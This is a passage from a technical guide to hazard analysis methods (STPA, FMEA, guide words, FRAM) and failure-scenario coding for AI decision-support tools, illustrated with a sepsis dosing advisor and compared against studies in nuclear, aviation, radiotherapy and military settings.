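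Tests of the model alone will not reveal such problems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied a program under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in preterm infants. They point out that even if an audit of its accuracy found nothing wrong, an infant could come to harm because a clinician trusted an imperfect alert too much or misunderstood it. Better explanations do not fully solve the problem either. In one scenario that Hagiwara and colleagues describe, a clinician misinterprets a technically correct explanation because it does not fit the way the clinician thinks about the case.

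### The tool as controller or as feedback

The last row of the control structure left open whether the tool controls the clinician or only informs them. According to Leveson and Thomas, control involves making deliberate decisions to achieve a goal, and usually involves authority. Triggering a response is not enough. For example, a high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading does not control the controller. By this test, the AI Clinician provides feedback, because the doctor is free to ignore it.

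Rismani and colleagues found that hospital policy can change whether an infant sepsis alert is feedback or a controller. The alert is feedback if physicians may use it as they see fit, but it becomes a controller if the hospital makes its use mandatory, because it then constrains their decisions. This is true even though the software is the same and is still called decision support.

Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results much. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will not consider in step 3 what happens if it is missing or late, but will do so in step 4. This reasoning holds for the AI Clinician when a suggestion is missing or late, but it is less convincing when the suggestion is wrong.

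Suppose the tool suggests no vasopressor for a patient with a blood pressure of 50, and the doctor notices the error and treats the patient properly. If the analyst models the tool as a source of feedback, the suggestion matters only as a possible cause of a mistake by the doctor, and an analyst who is confident in the doctors may never record it. Modeling the tool as a controller makes the suggestion itself an unsafe control action, which the developers have to prevent however good the doctors are.

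Whether analysts treat the tool as a controller or as a source of feedback also affects how closely they examine it. For a controller, they ask how it represents the process it controls and what information it needs, which here leads them to the four-hour average and the fluid losses that nobody records. For a source of feedback, they ask why the message was wrong, and they may accept "the model was inaccurate" as an answer without looking further.

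Modelling the tool only as a controller creates a different problem, because it places the doctor below the tool in the diagram. A doctor who rejects the tool's advice then looks like a part that failed to carry out a command. An analyst could therefore count it as a failure when doctors adjust poor advice, as many doctors did in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues.

It makes sense to model an advisory tool as both a controller and a source of feedback. The tool gets its own process model and its own list of unsafe suggestions, while the doctor sits above it in the control structure with the authority to reject them. When analysts examine the doctor's unsafe actions, they consider the suggestions again as feedback. Some scenarios will appear twice, and the team should merge them before counting them. If management later makes the tool compulsory, the team should redraw the diagram.

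Hagiwara and colleagues took roughly this approach, treating both the clinician and the diagnostic system as controllers. They identified 12 unsafe control actions, including the system giving a misleading diagnosis and the clinician failing to check the diagnosis properly or disregarding the system altogether. They traced these to 22 loss scenarios involving limits of the algorithm, computing resources, interface design and clinicians' trust.

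### Adapting STPA to systems that learn

The control structure above does not include the developers, although the 08:00 scenario depends on their decision to use four-hour blocks. Two groups of researchers have extended STPA to cover such decisions.

Rismani and colleagues carried out STPA on three systems: the infant sepsis alert, a reinforcement-learning program in Canada that sets insulin doses without a person in the loop, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps the four steps but changes how analysts carry them out:

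- In step 1, analysts consider a wider range of losses. For the infant alert, these include the clinicians' time, the physician's reputation and patient privacy as well as the infants' lives. Analysts also draw the system's boundaries around processes such as data collection, model development and clinical use, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns from them.
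- In step 2, a component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another.
- Step 3 needs little change, though whether an action is unsafe often depends more on the social setting than on technical timing. Many of the unsafe actions in the case studies came from poor design decisions or from teams that did not communicate.
- In step 4, analysts add scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use of the tool outpaces the safeguards.

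When the AI Clinician's developers choose the length of the time block, PHASE treats that choice as a control action. The choice is unsafe when a patient's blood pressure can collapse within a single block. The developers knew that their blocks were coarse, but the analysis would connect that weakness to a particular patient at 08:00.

The addition to step 4 is less new than Rismani and colleagues suggest, since Leveson and Thomas already ask whether a control algorithm has become inadequate over time. A separate reminder is still useful for software that developers can retrain at any time. The evidence for PHASE as a whole is thin. One researcher carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The analysis of the infant alert relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with its developers. Nobody compared the results with those of ordinary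 STPA on the same systems. Rismani and colleagues also concede that a diagram of commands and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. This matters on a ward where a doctor and an experienced nurse may decide a dose together.

The other extension came out of a literature survey. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning or to robots and autonomous vehicles. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none examined the inside of the learned model. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and only one paper covered health care.

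Qi and colleagues' method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of development: preparing the data, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. It also divides the model into its layers. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake for cars that uses reinforcement learning, starting from another team's published STPA of such brakes. Using the new loops, they found developers' mistakes, such as a reward function that leaves out some of the system's goals. Inside the neural network, they found that a filter with too large a window could miss details of the scene.

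Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA, but slower and more complex. The ratings are their own, and they acknowledge that a diagram with more control actions will naturally produce more unsafe ones. An entry such as "Incomplete reward function design" also lacks context, so an analyst cannot tell when the omission is dangerous.

The AI Clinician has no layers to analyse, but analysing its development loops would be useful. A proper entry would be "developers reward only survival when abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can injure the patient". That entry points to changing how developers train the model, as Jia and colleagues did in their redesign. An analysis confined to the ward would more likely end by warning doctors to watch for sudden jumps in dose.

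## Choosing a method and checking the list for gaps

A hospital preparing to use the AI Clinician could analyse it with FMEA, guide words or STPA, but probably lacks the staff to do all three thoroughly. Knowing which method finds the most hazards would help, but this is hard to test fairly. According to the University of York's guidance *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, which uses an autonomous infusion pump as its example, other factors always affect a comparison of methods. Two analysts who use the same method find different things. If one analyst applies both methods, they bring what they learned from the first to the second. A nurse in the room may also happen to mention a hazard that neither method would have prompted.

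### Three comparisons

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) compared STPA with an existing risk model at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. The comparison covered a backup system that pumps water into the pool where spent fuel cools. Engineers had already used FMEA to find 40 failure modes in the system's 27 components, and a separate human reliability analysis to find four operator errors. Using STPA, Koivisto found all 40 failure modes, as well as scenarios similar to the four operator errors.

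The STPA also described the human errors more fully. For example, it distinguished an operator who follows the wrong procedure from one who cannot reach the valves because of flooding or radiation. Koivisto still saw "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". Industry experts thought the control diagram was the most useful part because it combined the contents of many documents in one figure. The cooling system has no automated control and no machine learning.

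In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) had two teams look for hazards in a planned fleet of driverless container carriers that would share roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams agreed on the system's boundaries beforehand, took about the same time and found mostly the same scenarios. Many of these were about commands that come late or in the wrong order, which both methods prompt analysts to consider.

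The teams noticed some differences between HAZOP and STPA. HAZOP analysts look for departures from the design, so they can overlook harm that the design itself causes. STPA analysts have to state the context of every scenario, but they need to know their method much better, and they produce long texts that give no quick overview. These are the participants' impressions, not backed by counts, and the study does not deal with machine learning.

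Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe the third and largest comparison in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored it. Experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that industry had already analysed by standard methods. The organisers revealed the systems' known safety problems only afterwards, so the participants could not tailor their analysis to them.

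Thomas and Van Houdt write that the participants found real flaws that other teams had overlooked, but their figures come from a survey. On every question, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed, and all of them said that STPA adds value beyond current practice. One question asked whether STPA would catch the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current methods do, but those problems were already widely known by then. The projects were also small, and Thomas is a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*.

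The engine control case in Thomas and Van Houdt's appendix is better evidence than the survey. The system had already been through the standard analyses, independent review and two years of flight tests when analysts applied STPA. They found a critical flaw and 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, and engineers had to make several late design changes. The FAA approved similar control systems on other aircraft without STPA, and on two occasions these later shut down both engines in operation, in the way the analysis had predicted. However, this is a single case, from a selection put together by one of the Handbook's co-authors.

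None of the three comparisons involves a machine-learning tool that advises an operator. Rismani and colleagues asked 30 machine-learning practitioners at six companies for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA, and concluded that both methods could give useful structure to the practitioners' work. But first reactions can't show which method finds more hazards.

### Does STPA find everything that older methods find?

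Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison with older methods, STPA has found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more, with less effort. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the Handbook gives no direct references for this.

The Loviisa results support the first part of the claim but contradict the part about effort, and the container teams saw no difference in time. "Many more" is harder to check because a longer list may only divide the same material more finely, as Koivisto notes of STPA scenarios.

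Finer description is sometimes useful, because an operator who cannot reach a flooded valve room needs a different remedy from one who has the wrong procedure. A better measure is therefore how many of the extra scenarios led someone to change the design or the procedures. Extra scenarios did lead to such changes for the engine control system. Koivisto reports no such change at Loviisa, and considers FMEA probably better suited to failures of single components.

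Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that a list is complete, because STPA and FMEA could produce the same 40 failure modes and both miss another.

### What a second method adds

Stefanakos and colleagues used two methods for different parts of their analysis of MammoBot, a breast X-ray robot. They first applied SHARD's guide words to each step of the procedure and listed 77 deviations. They then used STPA to analyse mistakes by the radiographer or the patient, and found 35 unsafe control actions and seven errors that could happen at any stage, such as misreading a status indicator.

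The team used these findings to tighten 19 existing safety and design requirements and add eight new ones. Of the 27, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. The team had deliberately left technical faults out of the STPA, so these counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

Using SHARD's guide words, the team found that a "stop" command might reach only some of the robot's motors. Using STPA, they found that a frightened patient might not report pain, so they required a check on the patient before every exposure. With both methods, they found that the robot's arms might move before the patient is still, either because the software plans the movement from provisional data (SHARD) or because the radiographer trusts the automated reading and accepts the posture too early (STPA). To address both causes, they required the robot to wait until the posture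 has been stable for a set time. These findings come from a model of the procedure, and nobody has yet tested whether the changes prevent harm.

The University of York guidance covers three other methods that a team could apply to an infusion pump:

- The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is for studying how everyday work varies and why. An analyst might ask why written prescriptions are rarely complete, although official guidance says they should be.
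- With SHERPA, a method for predicting human error, analysts break a task into steps and look for slips, such as sticking a label on the wrong syringe. They would be unlikely to consider a network fault that cuts the pump off from the hospital's records.
- SMART is a toolset built around bowtie diagrams, which show the barriers that prevent a hazard and those that limit the harm. It suits technical problems, such as a pump that wrongly assumes it has permission to go outside clinical guidelines, but tends to leave out the psychology.

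FRAM could be particularly useful for the AI Clinician, which depends on what staff enter in the record. If nurses on a busy night enter fluid totals in batches, the tool works from old data. An FMEA team might write "late data entry" and recommend a reminder, whereas a FRAM analyst would try to find out why batching makes sense to the nurses.

### Language models as assistants

A language model can draft an FMEA table or a list of unsafe control actions in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several measurements of the quality of such drafts. Diemert and Weber found something useful in 64% of a model's answers. S. Qi and colleagues had four models carry out HAZOP studies, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote.

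These figures measure different things, because an answer can contain something useful and still be mostly wrong. The studies date from 2023 to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Siddique's text and reference list name different authors for another study in the collection, so anyone relying on the figures should check the original papers.

The radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues shows more fully what experts gain. The experts rejected 44 of the models' suggestions as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and only three of the rest exceeded the team's threshold for high risk. Even the highest-rated suggestion, the skipped quality check, resembled an entry in an earlier analysis. The earlier entry listed excessive trust in the software as the cause, while the new one listed confusion over who was responsible for the check. Whether this difference makes it a new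 failure mode is debatable, but it does suggest a different remedy, which is to assign the check to a named person.

The models were much worse at rating risks. Their risk priority numbers averaged 110, while the experts' averaged 36. The two rankings scored 0.53 on a measure of agreement where a random ordering would score about 0.5, though Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement. A team can reasonably ask a model for ideas but should do the rating itself.

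*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a program meant to tie a model's suggestions to evidence. The user chooses an outcome, such as damage to an aircraft, and HaGen writes a sequence of events that could lead to it, in the style of the confidential reports that pilots and controllers send to NASA. It also shows the most similar real reports so that an analyst can compare them with the generated one.

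Putting examples in the prompt raised the share of valid scenarios by about 52% in relative terms, while simple extra training lowered it. But a scenario only had to have the right format, use permitted values and end in the requested outcome to count as valid. Mascia and colleagues measure realism by similarity to a past report, so a new kind of hazard would score badly. The approach would also be little help with the AI Clinician's advice, because no hospital uses the tool routinely and so there are no incident reports to draw on.

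### How a draft can narrow the search

Siddique is more concerned about how a draft affects the people who check it. They tend to think of hazards similar to the ones already listed. Checking the entries takes time they could have spent looking for missing ones. If they do think of a hazard the model left out, they may doubt themselves and drop it. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

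Suppose a model drafts an FMEA for the AI Clinician that covers sensor faults, network outages and wrong doses. The reviewers correct some ratings and add a row for a failed laboratory feed. They may never ask which hours of data the 08:00 suggestion covers, because the draft has no row on a similar problem.

Siddique estimates the damage with a simple model. An analyst working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the language model finds 65%. If reading the draft had no effect on the analyst, the two together would find 95%. Siddique then assumes that:

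- the draft leaves 80% of the possible hazards within the analyst's view;
- the analyst spends 30% of the effort on looking for new ones;
- the analyst keeps 70% of the findings that the model lacks;
- the analyst has 60% of the usual time.

Multiplying these factors together leaves the analyst with about a tenth of their ability to find what the model missed. The total falls to 68%, lower than the analyst's total when working alone. If the analyst instead writes a list first, then asks the model to look for gaps, the total is 90%.

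Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety work, so the percentages are no more reliable than the guesses behind them. One of the comparisons is also misleading. Three analysts and a model, all working separately, score 88%, compared with 68% for a single reviewer with a draft. But the three analysts still score 88% if the model is removed from Siddique's formula and everything else stays the same.

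There is some evidence for this effect. Siddique cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. Consultants are not safety engineers, but analysts should still write their own list before seeing a draft, because this precaution takes little effort. In the study by Nair and colleagues, human experts similarly completed their analyses of the radiotherapy tool before the models added to them.

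### A working rule

A team should choose a method according to the question it needs to answer.

| Question | Method | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if this sensor, data feed or function fails? | FMEA | Engineers who maintain it; clinicians who can judge the effect |
| What if the advice is missing, late or wrong? | Guide words (HAZOP or SHARD) | An experienced facilitator; developers; the doctors and nurses who receive the advice |
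| How could a patient come to harm when everything works as designed? | STPA | An experienced STPA facilitator; developers; ward staff; someone who sets hospital policy |
| What slips could people make in this task? | SHERPA | Staff who do the task; a human-factors specialist |
| Why does real work differ from the procedure? | FRAM | Staff from several shifts, including nights |

For an advisory tool, it makes sense to start with a fairly coarse STPA, because such a tool can do harm even when nothing fails, and STPA analysts look for hazards of that kind. The comparisons do not prove that STPA finds more hazards overall. After the STPA, the team can apply guide words to each message between the tool and the operator, and FMEA to the components that matter most.

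This advice depends on having a suitable facilitator. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend someone with years of experience with large STPA projects, and warn that success is limited without one. In HAZOP, only the facilitator needs to know the method well. A hospital that cannot find an STPA facilitator would probably do better with a well-run guide-word study than with a poor STPA.

The people who will use the tool or be affected by it matter as much to the analysis as the facilitator. The MammoBot team included a radiographer and consulted a spinal injury charity about the patients' side of the procedure. For the AI Clinician, the team needs at least a bedside nurse, a junior doctor who works nights, a developer and someone who maintains the records system.

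No test can show that a list is complete, but several signs suggest that it is too short:

- Every scenario starts with a broken part or a wrong output. The list then has nothing like the 08:00 case, in which everything worked.
- The list refers only to "the user", as if doctors and nurses had the same knowledge and authority.
- Nobody has considered that two people might each assume the other had checked the advice.
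- The team has left a guide word or a type of unsafe control action blank without giving a reason.
- Two analysts who worked separately have few important scenarios in common, even after someone has merged their entries to the same level of detail. Each has probably missed a good deal, and a third analyst would find more.
- Nearly all the entries come from a language model's draft, and the analysts have only edited them.
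- A known incident is missing. The team's organiser can hold back some of the ward's incident reports, as the aviation organisers did with known problems, and see afterwards whether the list covers them.

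## Sorting failure scenarios into categories

A team that has worked through STPA, guide words and FMEA may have a hundred or more failure scenarios for the AI Clinician. Sorting them groups scenarios with a shared cause, so the team can see that a misplaced pressure sensor and a late fluid entry both require better data checks. The hospital can also give each category an owner, such as the records department or whoever runs staff training. If staff later report real events under the same categories, the hospital can compare how often each kind occurs, which it can't learn from the number of scenarios in each category.

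### Cause, step or consequence

Analysts can sort failure scenarios by what went wrong, by the step where it went wrong, or by the harm that could follow. The table shows all three for ten illustrative scenarios. If a scenario has several causes, the table gives the earliest.

| Scenario | Cause | Step | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure sensor sits too low and reads too high; tool suggests no vasopressor | Bad input data | Recording data | Untreated low pressure |
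| 2. Night staff enter fluid totals late; tool suggests more fluid than the patient needs | Bad input data | Recording data | Too much fluid |
| 3. Damaged pressure line reads too low; tool suggests the highest vasopressor dose | Bad input data | Recording data | Pressure too high |
| 4. Suggested vasopressor dose jumps between two blocks | Unpredictable output | Computing advice | Pressure too high |
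| 5. Doctor knows that the tool cannot take account of swelling, but accepts more fluid without looking at the patient | Overreliance | Deciding on the dose | Too much fluid |
| 6. Pressure falls at 08:30; doctor waits for the tool's next suggestion at noon | Overreliance | Deciding on the dose | Untreated low pressure |
| 7. Screen does not show which hours the 08:00 suggestion covers; doctor takes a collapse for a passing dip | Interface | Deciding on the dose | Untreated low pressure |
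| 8. Doctor dismisses good advice to lower the vasopressor | Ignored advice | Deciding on the dose | Pressure too high |
| 9. Tool is off for planned maintenance; junior doctor has never set a dose unaided and starts too late | Operator preparedness | Deciding on the dose | Untreated low pressure |
| 10. Unit is short of nurses; nobody sees the order for a higher dose | Organisation | Giving the dose | Untreated low pressure |

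How a hospital sorts the failure scenarios can affect which fix it chooses. Sorting them by cause makes bad input data the largest category, with three scenarios, and a manager might spend the safety budget on the records system. Sorting by step makes deciding on the dose the largest, with five scenarios, and the manager might pay for training for doctors. Sorting by consequence makes untreated low pressure the largest, also with five, and the hospital might buy a better alarm.

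Developers need to know the cause, a ward manager can use the step to place a check that catches several causes at once, and severity ratings start from the consequence. The team should therefore record all three in separate columns. If "overreliance", "data entry" and "overdose" were alternatives in a single list, one scenario could belong under all of them. *Taxonomy Definitions*, a guide for investigators of British military air safety reports, has separate codes for the outcome, the cause and the causal factors, and investigators must fill in each.

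### Tests for each category

Most of what can go wrong with an advisory tool falls into seven categories, each defined by a cause. For each category, coders (the people who assign scenarios to categories) need a question to ask and an example that shows where the category ends.

| Category | Question for the coder | A similar case that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable output | Was the content or quality of the advice something the operator could not have anticipated from the situation and past experience of the tool? | The tool makes an error that its users know well |
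| Overreliance | Was the advice or silence wrong, did the operator follow it, and could the operator have noticed? | One faulty sensor misleads both the tool and the bedside monitor |
| Operator preparedness | Did the operator lack the knowledge, practice, time or authority to judge the advice or work without it? | A trained doctor with time to spare does not look at the patient |
| Bad input data | Did a reading that the tool is designed to use arrive wrong, late or not at all? | The tool has no input for visible swelling |
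| Interface | Did the screen hide or distort something the operator needed to know? | The screen clearly shows a wrong dose |
| Ignored advice | Was the advice good, and did the operator reject it or act on it too late? | A doctor rejects a bad dose |
| Organisation | Did a rule, a staffing level or an unclear division of duties contribute? | A nurse with a normal workload forgets an order |

Almost any bad advice looks strange in hindsight. To test whether an output was unpredictable, coders can show the patient's data to a few doctors who know the tool well, with the advice hidden, and ask what dose they expect the tool to recommend and how far they would trust its advice. The output counts as unpredictable if the dose is well outside the range they expected, or if they expected sound advice and the tool gave poor advice. A known flaw does not count as unpredictable output. If the developers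 knew about it but nobody told the doctors, the problem is preparedness, although the developers may still be the right people to fix it.

Hindsight also distorts judgements about overreliance. A coder who knows that the patient died will be quicker to decide that the doctor should have noticed the error. Hiding the outcome from coders helps, as does recording what information the doctor had and how long a check would have taken.

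Preparedness and organisation overlap, because managers decide how much time and authority the staff have. If a hospital rule makes a registrar wait for a consultant before departing from the tool's advice, both categories apply, because the rule limits the registrar's authority. Training problems can be divided in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Coding Scheme for Human Factors*, which it applies to inspection and event reports, has separate codes for a problem with the training process and a gap in an individual's knowledge. A problem with the process calls for a new course, while an individual's gap could perhaps be fixed by an hour with a colleague.

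Some scenarios will not fit any category. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's guide to coding reports about medical devices (IMDRF, 2026) has separate codes for "no appropriate term" and "insufficient information", and a hospital should copy this distinction. If several scenarios about tampering are coded "no appropriate term", the scheme needs a category for security. Many scenarios under "insufficient information" mean that the analysts have to write fuller descriptions.

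### One code or several

Suppose the AI Clinician triples its suggested vasopressor dose after a small change in the patient's condition. A doctor who is new to the unit accepts the suggestion without comparing it with the current infusion. Nobody has told the doctor that the suggested dose can change this sharply.

If experienced users would not have expected the jump, the output was unpredictable. The missing training is a gap in preparedness. Overreliance is harder to judge, because "could have noticed" might refer to this doctor or to one who had the training. A reasonable rule is to ask what any qualified doctor would notice without special knowledge of the tool. The pump showed the current rate, and tripling a vasopressor dose needs a reason no matter who suggests it, so overreliance applies as well. Overreliance would not apply if only someone who understood the tool's 750 states could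 have spotted the error.

A team that allows only one code per scenario must choose between unpredictable output, which began the chain; the doctor's check, which was the last chance to stop it; and training, which may be the cheapest remedy. Each choice is defensible, but each adds one to the count for a different category.

IMDRF uses several codes for an event and lists the most relevant first, though the rules vary between regulators. In an example from its guide, an AI program failed to flag pneumonia on the chest X-ray of a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who later needed intensive care. The training data had included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The event gets 12 codes from seven lists, including "false negative result" for the problem, one for faulty AI training as the cause, and five for the effects on the patient's health. None of the codes records whether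 a radiologist had relied on the false negative result.

Giving each scenario a single code makes the totals add up to the number of scenarios and gives every scenario an obvious owner. Giving a scenario several codes preserves combinations, such as odd advice reaching untrained staff, but adding up the codes then counts some scenarios more than once. The best compromise is to apply every category whose test the scenario meets and mark the one that comes first in the sequence of events as primary. Reports should then use the number of scenarios as the denominator and warn that the percentages can add up to more than 100.

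IMDRF wants the codes for the observed problem to keep describing what people saw at the time, while the codes for the cause can change as the investigation proceeds. Under the same rule, a hospital could not replace "doctor accepted a tripled dose" with "model error" after the developers found a bug.

### Air-defence aids at the Naval Postgraduate School

A student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School shows what happens when a team applies several codes to a whole list. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, analysed hypothetical AI tools that recommend how to respond to missiles and aircraft. They sorted failures into four types:

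- **Operational:** a system, or the connection between systems, does not work properly.
- **AI/ML programming:** the software contains an error, such as identifying a hostile aircraft as harmless.
- **Human-machine interaction:** a user misinterprets the tool, distrusts it or struggles with its interface.
- **Adversarial attack:** an enemy attacks or manipulates the system.

The team invented three scenarios and worked backwards from the accident in each to the failures that could cause it. In the first, a missile that may carry a nuclear warhead is heading for the United States, and the tool's recommendation conflicts with the crew's standard procedures. In the second, a destroyer's tool has encountered only harmless drone swarms and does not identify a smaller swarm as an attack. In the third, two tools at different levels of command give conflicting recommendations about whether an airfield's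 defenders should deal first with bombers or cruise missiles.

This produced 29 failure modes with 44 type codes between them: 19 operational, 15 programming, eight human-machine and two adversarial. Cruz and colleagues conclude that operational and programming failures were the most common. But 14 failure modes have more than one code, and among the 15 with a single code, operational and programming are tied at seven each. If the team had allowed only one code per failure mode, the operational total could have ranged from seven to 19 and the programming total from seven to 15, depending on how they resolved the overlaps. The "operational" code is also very broad, covering outdated procedures, limited training and mistrust of the tool.

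Sorting by step was even less informative. Cruz and colleagues divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed. They defined communicating to include the decision about how to respond, so any failure of a decision aid was almost bound to involve that step, and all 29 failure modes did. This result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that communication is essential.

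The comparison lists no failure mode under more than one scenario, because each is worded to fit its own scenario. Two themes still recur in all three. The first is late advice. The missile-defence tool is slow to recommend a response, the ship's tool is slow to recommend an engagement, and the higher-level tool at the airfield is slow to update its advice. The second is a poor choice of countermeasure, which appears as a miscalculation in the missile scenario, an ineffective engagement in the ship scenario and a bad assignment of forces at the airfield. A category for each theme would have made the pattern obvious.

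The team then rated the likelihood and impact of each failure mode and of ten hazards common to most computer systems, such as power loss.

| Source of the failure | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common computer hazards | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Missile defence | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Ship and drones | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Airfield | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **9** | **18** | **15** |

These totals count three failure modes from the missile scenario twice, because each appears at two levels of risk. A miscalculation of impact is a moderate risk when it leads to the wrong target and a high risk when it affects where or when the interceptor strikes. This is reasonable, since the same failure can have different consequences. A late recommendation seems to be listed twice by mistake, since the detailed assessment rates it low but the summary of high risks includes it.

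Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not quantify the risks of systems that did not exist, so they relied on their own experience. Their final ratings are also inconsistent. In the text, they rate mistrust, poor training data and bias as equally severe but different in probability, while in the chart the three differ in severity. They rate the probability of bias as "low" in one passage and "medium-high" in another. The study is useful as a collection of possible failures, but its totals are a poor guide to which type of failure deserves the most money.

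The list of 29 failure modes also omits an important one, overreliance, even though the study's conclusion cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner, as a case of overconfidence in a combat system. The drone scenario has no human-machine codes, although sailors who waited for the tool to warn them would be taking the absence of a warning to mean there was no threat. The team rated the impact of user error as minor because the AI would be making the recommendations, but that reasoning holds only if the recommendations are right.

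Other researchers do include overreliance but disagree about where it belongs. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, list excessive trust as a failure mode and keep root causes, such as biased training data, separate. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, list it as a failure mode too, but they also put "overreliance" among their root causes, under the same heading as insufficient training. A team that recorded both under one heading could not tell how often poor training leads to overreliance. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, discusses overreliance on military tools under institutional failures. Totals from these schemes are therefore not comparable, even where the headings sound alike.

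Nagy and Miller also multiply 31 root causes by 15 weapon functions to get at least 465 combinations for safety reviewers to assess. A grid like this can prompt analysts to consider combinations they might have missed, but many may never occur.

### Finer categories for the operator

A hospital with many scenarios about people may want to divide them further. *STPA loss scenarios for human-systems integration* (2025), which four employees of the aircraft manufacturer Embraer prepared for a STAMP workshop at MIT, offers eleven categories for the human side of an STPA. The table applies them to the AI Clinician and gives the closest match for each among the seven causes above.

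| Embraer category | Possible sepsis scenario | Closest cause above |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive workload | Doctor with six unstable patients accepts a dose without reading it properly | Operator preparedness (time) |
| Low workload | Nurse's attention drifts on a quiet night | None |
| Fatigue | Tired registrar misreads a dose | None |
| Training: technical information | Manual is wrong about which hours of data the tool uses | Operator preparedness |
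| Training: procedure | Doctor does not know how to set a dose unaided | Operator preparedness |
| Mental model | Doctor assumes that the tool works like one at another hospital | Operator preparedness |
| Security | Someone changes an order from a colleague's account | None |
| Interface | Pump menu makes it easy to enter ten times the dose | Interface |
| Situational awareness | Doctor does not realise that the patient needs a vasopressor | Depends on the reason |
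| Complacency | Doctor assumes that the tool has already adjusted the infusion | Overreliance |
| Incapacitation | The only doctor on duty collapses | None |

Fatigue and low workload are useful additions, because well-trained doctors with enough time can still make mistakes when tired or when they have too little to do. Complacency fits an advisory tool less well, because Embraer defines it as a belief that the automation will perform the action, and the AI Clinician never gives drugs. The scheme has no obvious place for a doctor who reads a wrong suggestion and follows it, and it has no category for rejecting good advice.

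Embraer matches the categories to five parts of the operator's thinking: mental processing and the operator's beliefs about the automation, the controlled process, the environment and other controllers. All eleven categories affect mental processing, so that link doesn't narrow the search. Fewer categories affect each type of belief. For example, only four affect beliefs about the automation, which gives an analyst a short list to check. Embraer provides no figures on whether the categories help analysts find more scenarios.

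### Checking that coders agree

Two people can apply the same definitions differently, even when the definitions are clear. In double coding, two coders categorize the same scenarios separately, and the team compares their answers before anyone discusses them. The percentage of scenarios on which the coders agree is easy to calculate but can mislead, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

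Suppose two coders decide whether overreliance applies to each of 50 scenarios:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 35 of the 50, or 0.70. Coder A chose "yes" half the time and coder B 40% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose "yes" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of cases and both choose "no" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so they would agree on 0.50 by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

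κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders had a kappa of 0.4, or 40% of the possible improvement over chance. Coder A found 25 cases of overreliance and coder B found 20, so if both had counted 22 scenarios in another category, they would disagree about which category was larger.

Kappa can be low for a rare category even when the coders nearly always agree. Suppose two coders review 50 scenarios for one category. Both choose "yes" for one scenario, both choose "no" for 45, and each chooses "yes" alone for two. They agree on 92%, but chance alone would produce about 89% agreement, so kappa is only 0.29. The team should look at the table of counts as well as kappa. If a scenario can have several codes, the team should also calculate kappa separately for each category, because good agreement on the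 "bad input data" category can hide poor agreement on "overreliance".

Subject knowledge may not be enough to make people classify failures consistently. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested a widely used scheme for classifying human error on incidents from military air traffic control. Agreement on the categories was low both among air traffic controllers and among human-factors specialists.

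When coders disagree, the scenario description may be incomplete. "Doctor accepts too much fluid" omits whether the patient was visibly swollen, so one coder may assume that the doctor could have noticed and the other may not. Adding that detail may resolve the disagreement. If the description is already complete, the team should revise the category definition and test it on new scenarios, because the coders will remember what they agreed about the old ones. Even a poor definition can produce high agreement, which shows only that the coders apply it consistently.

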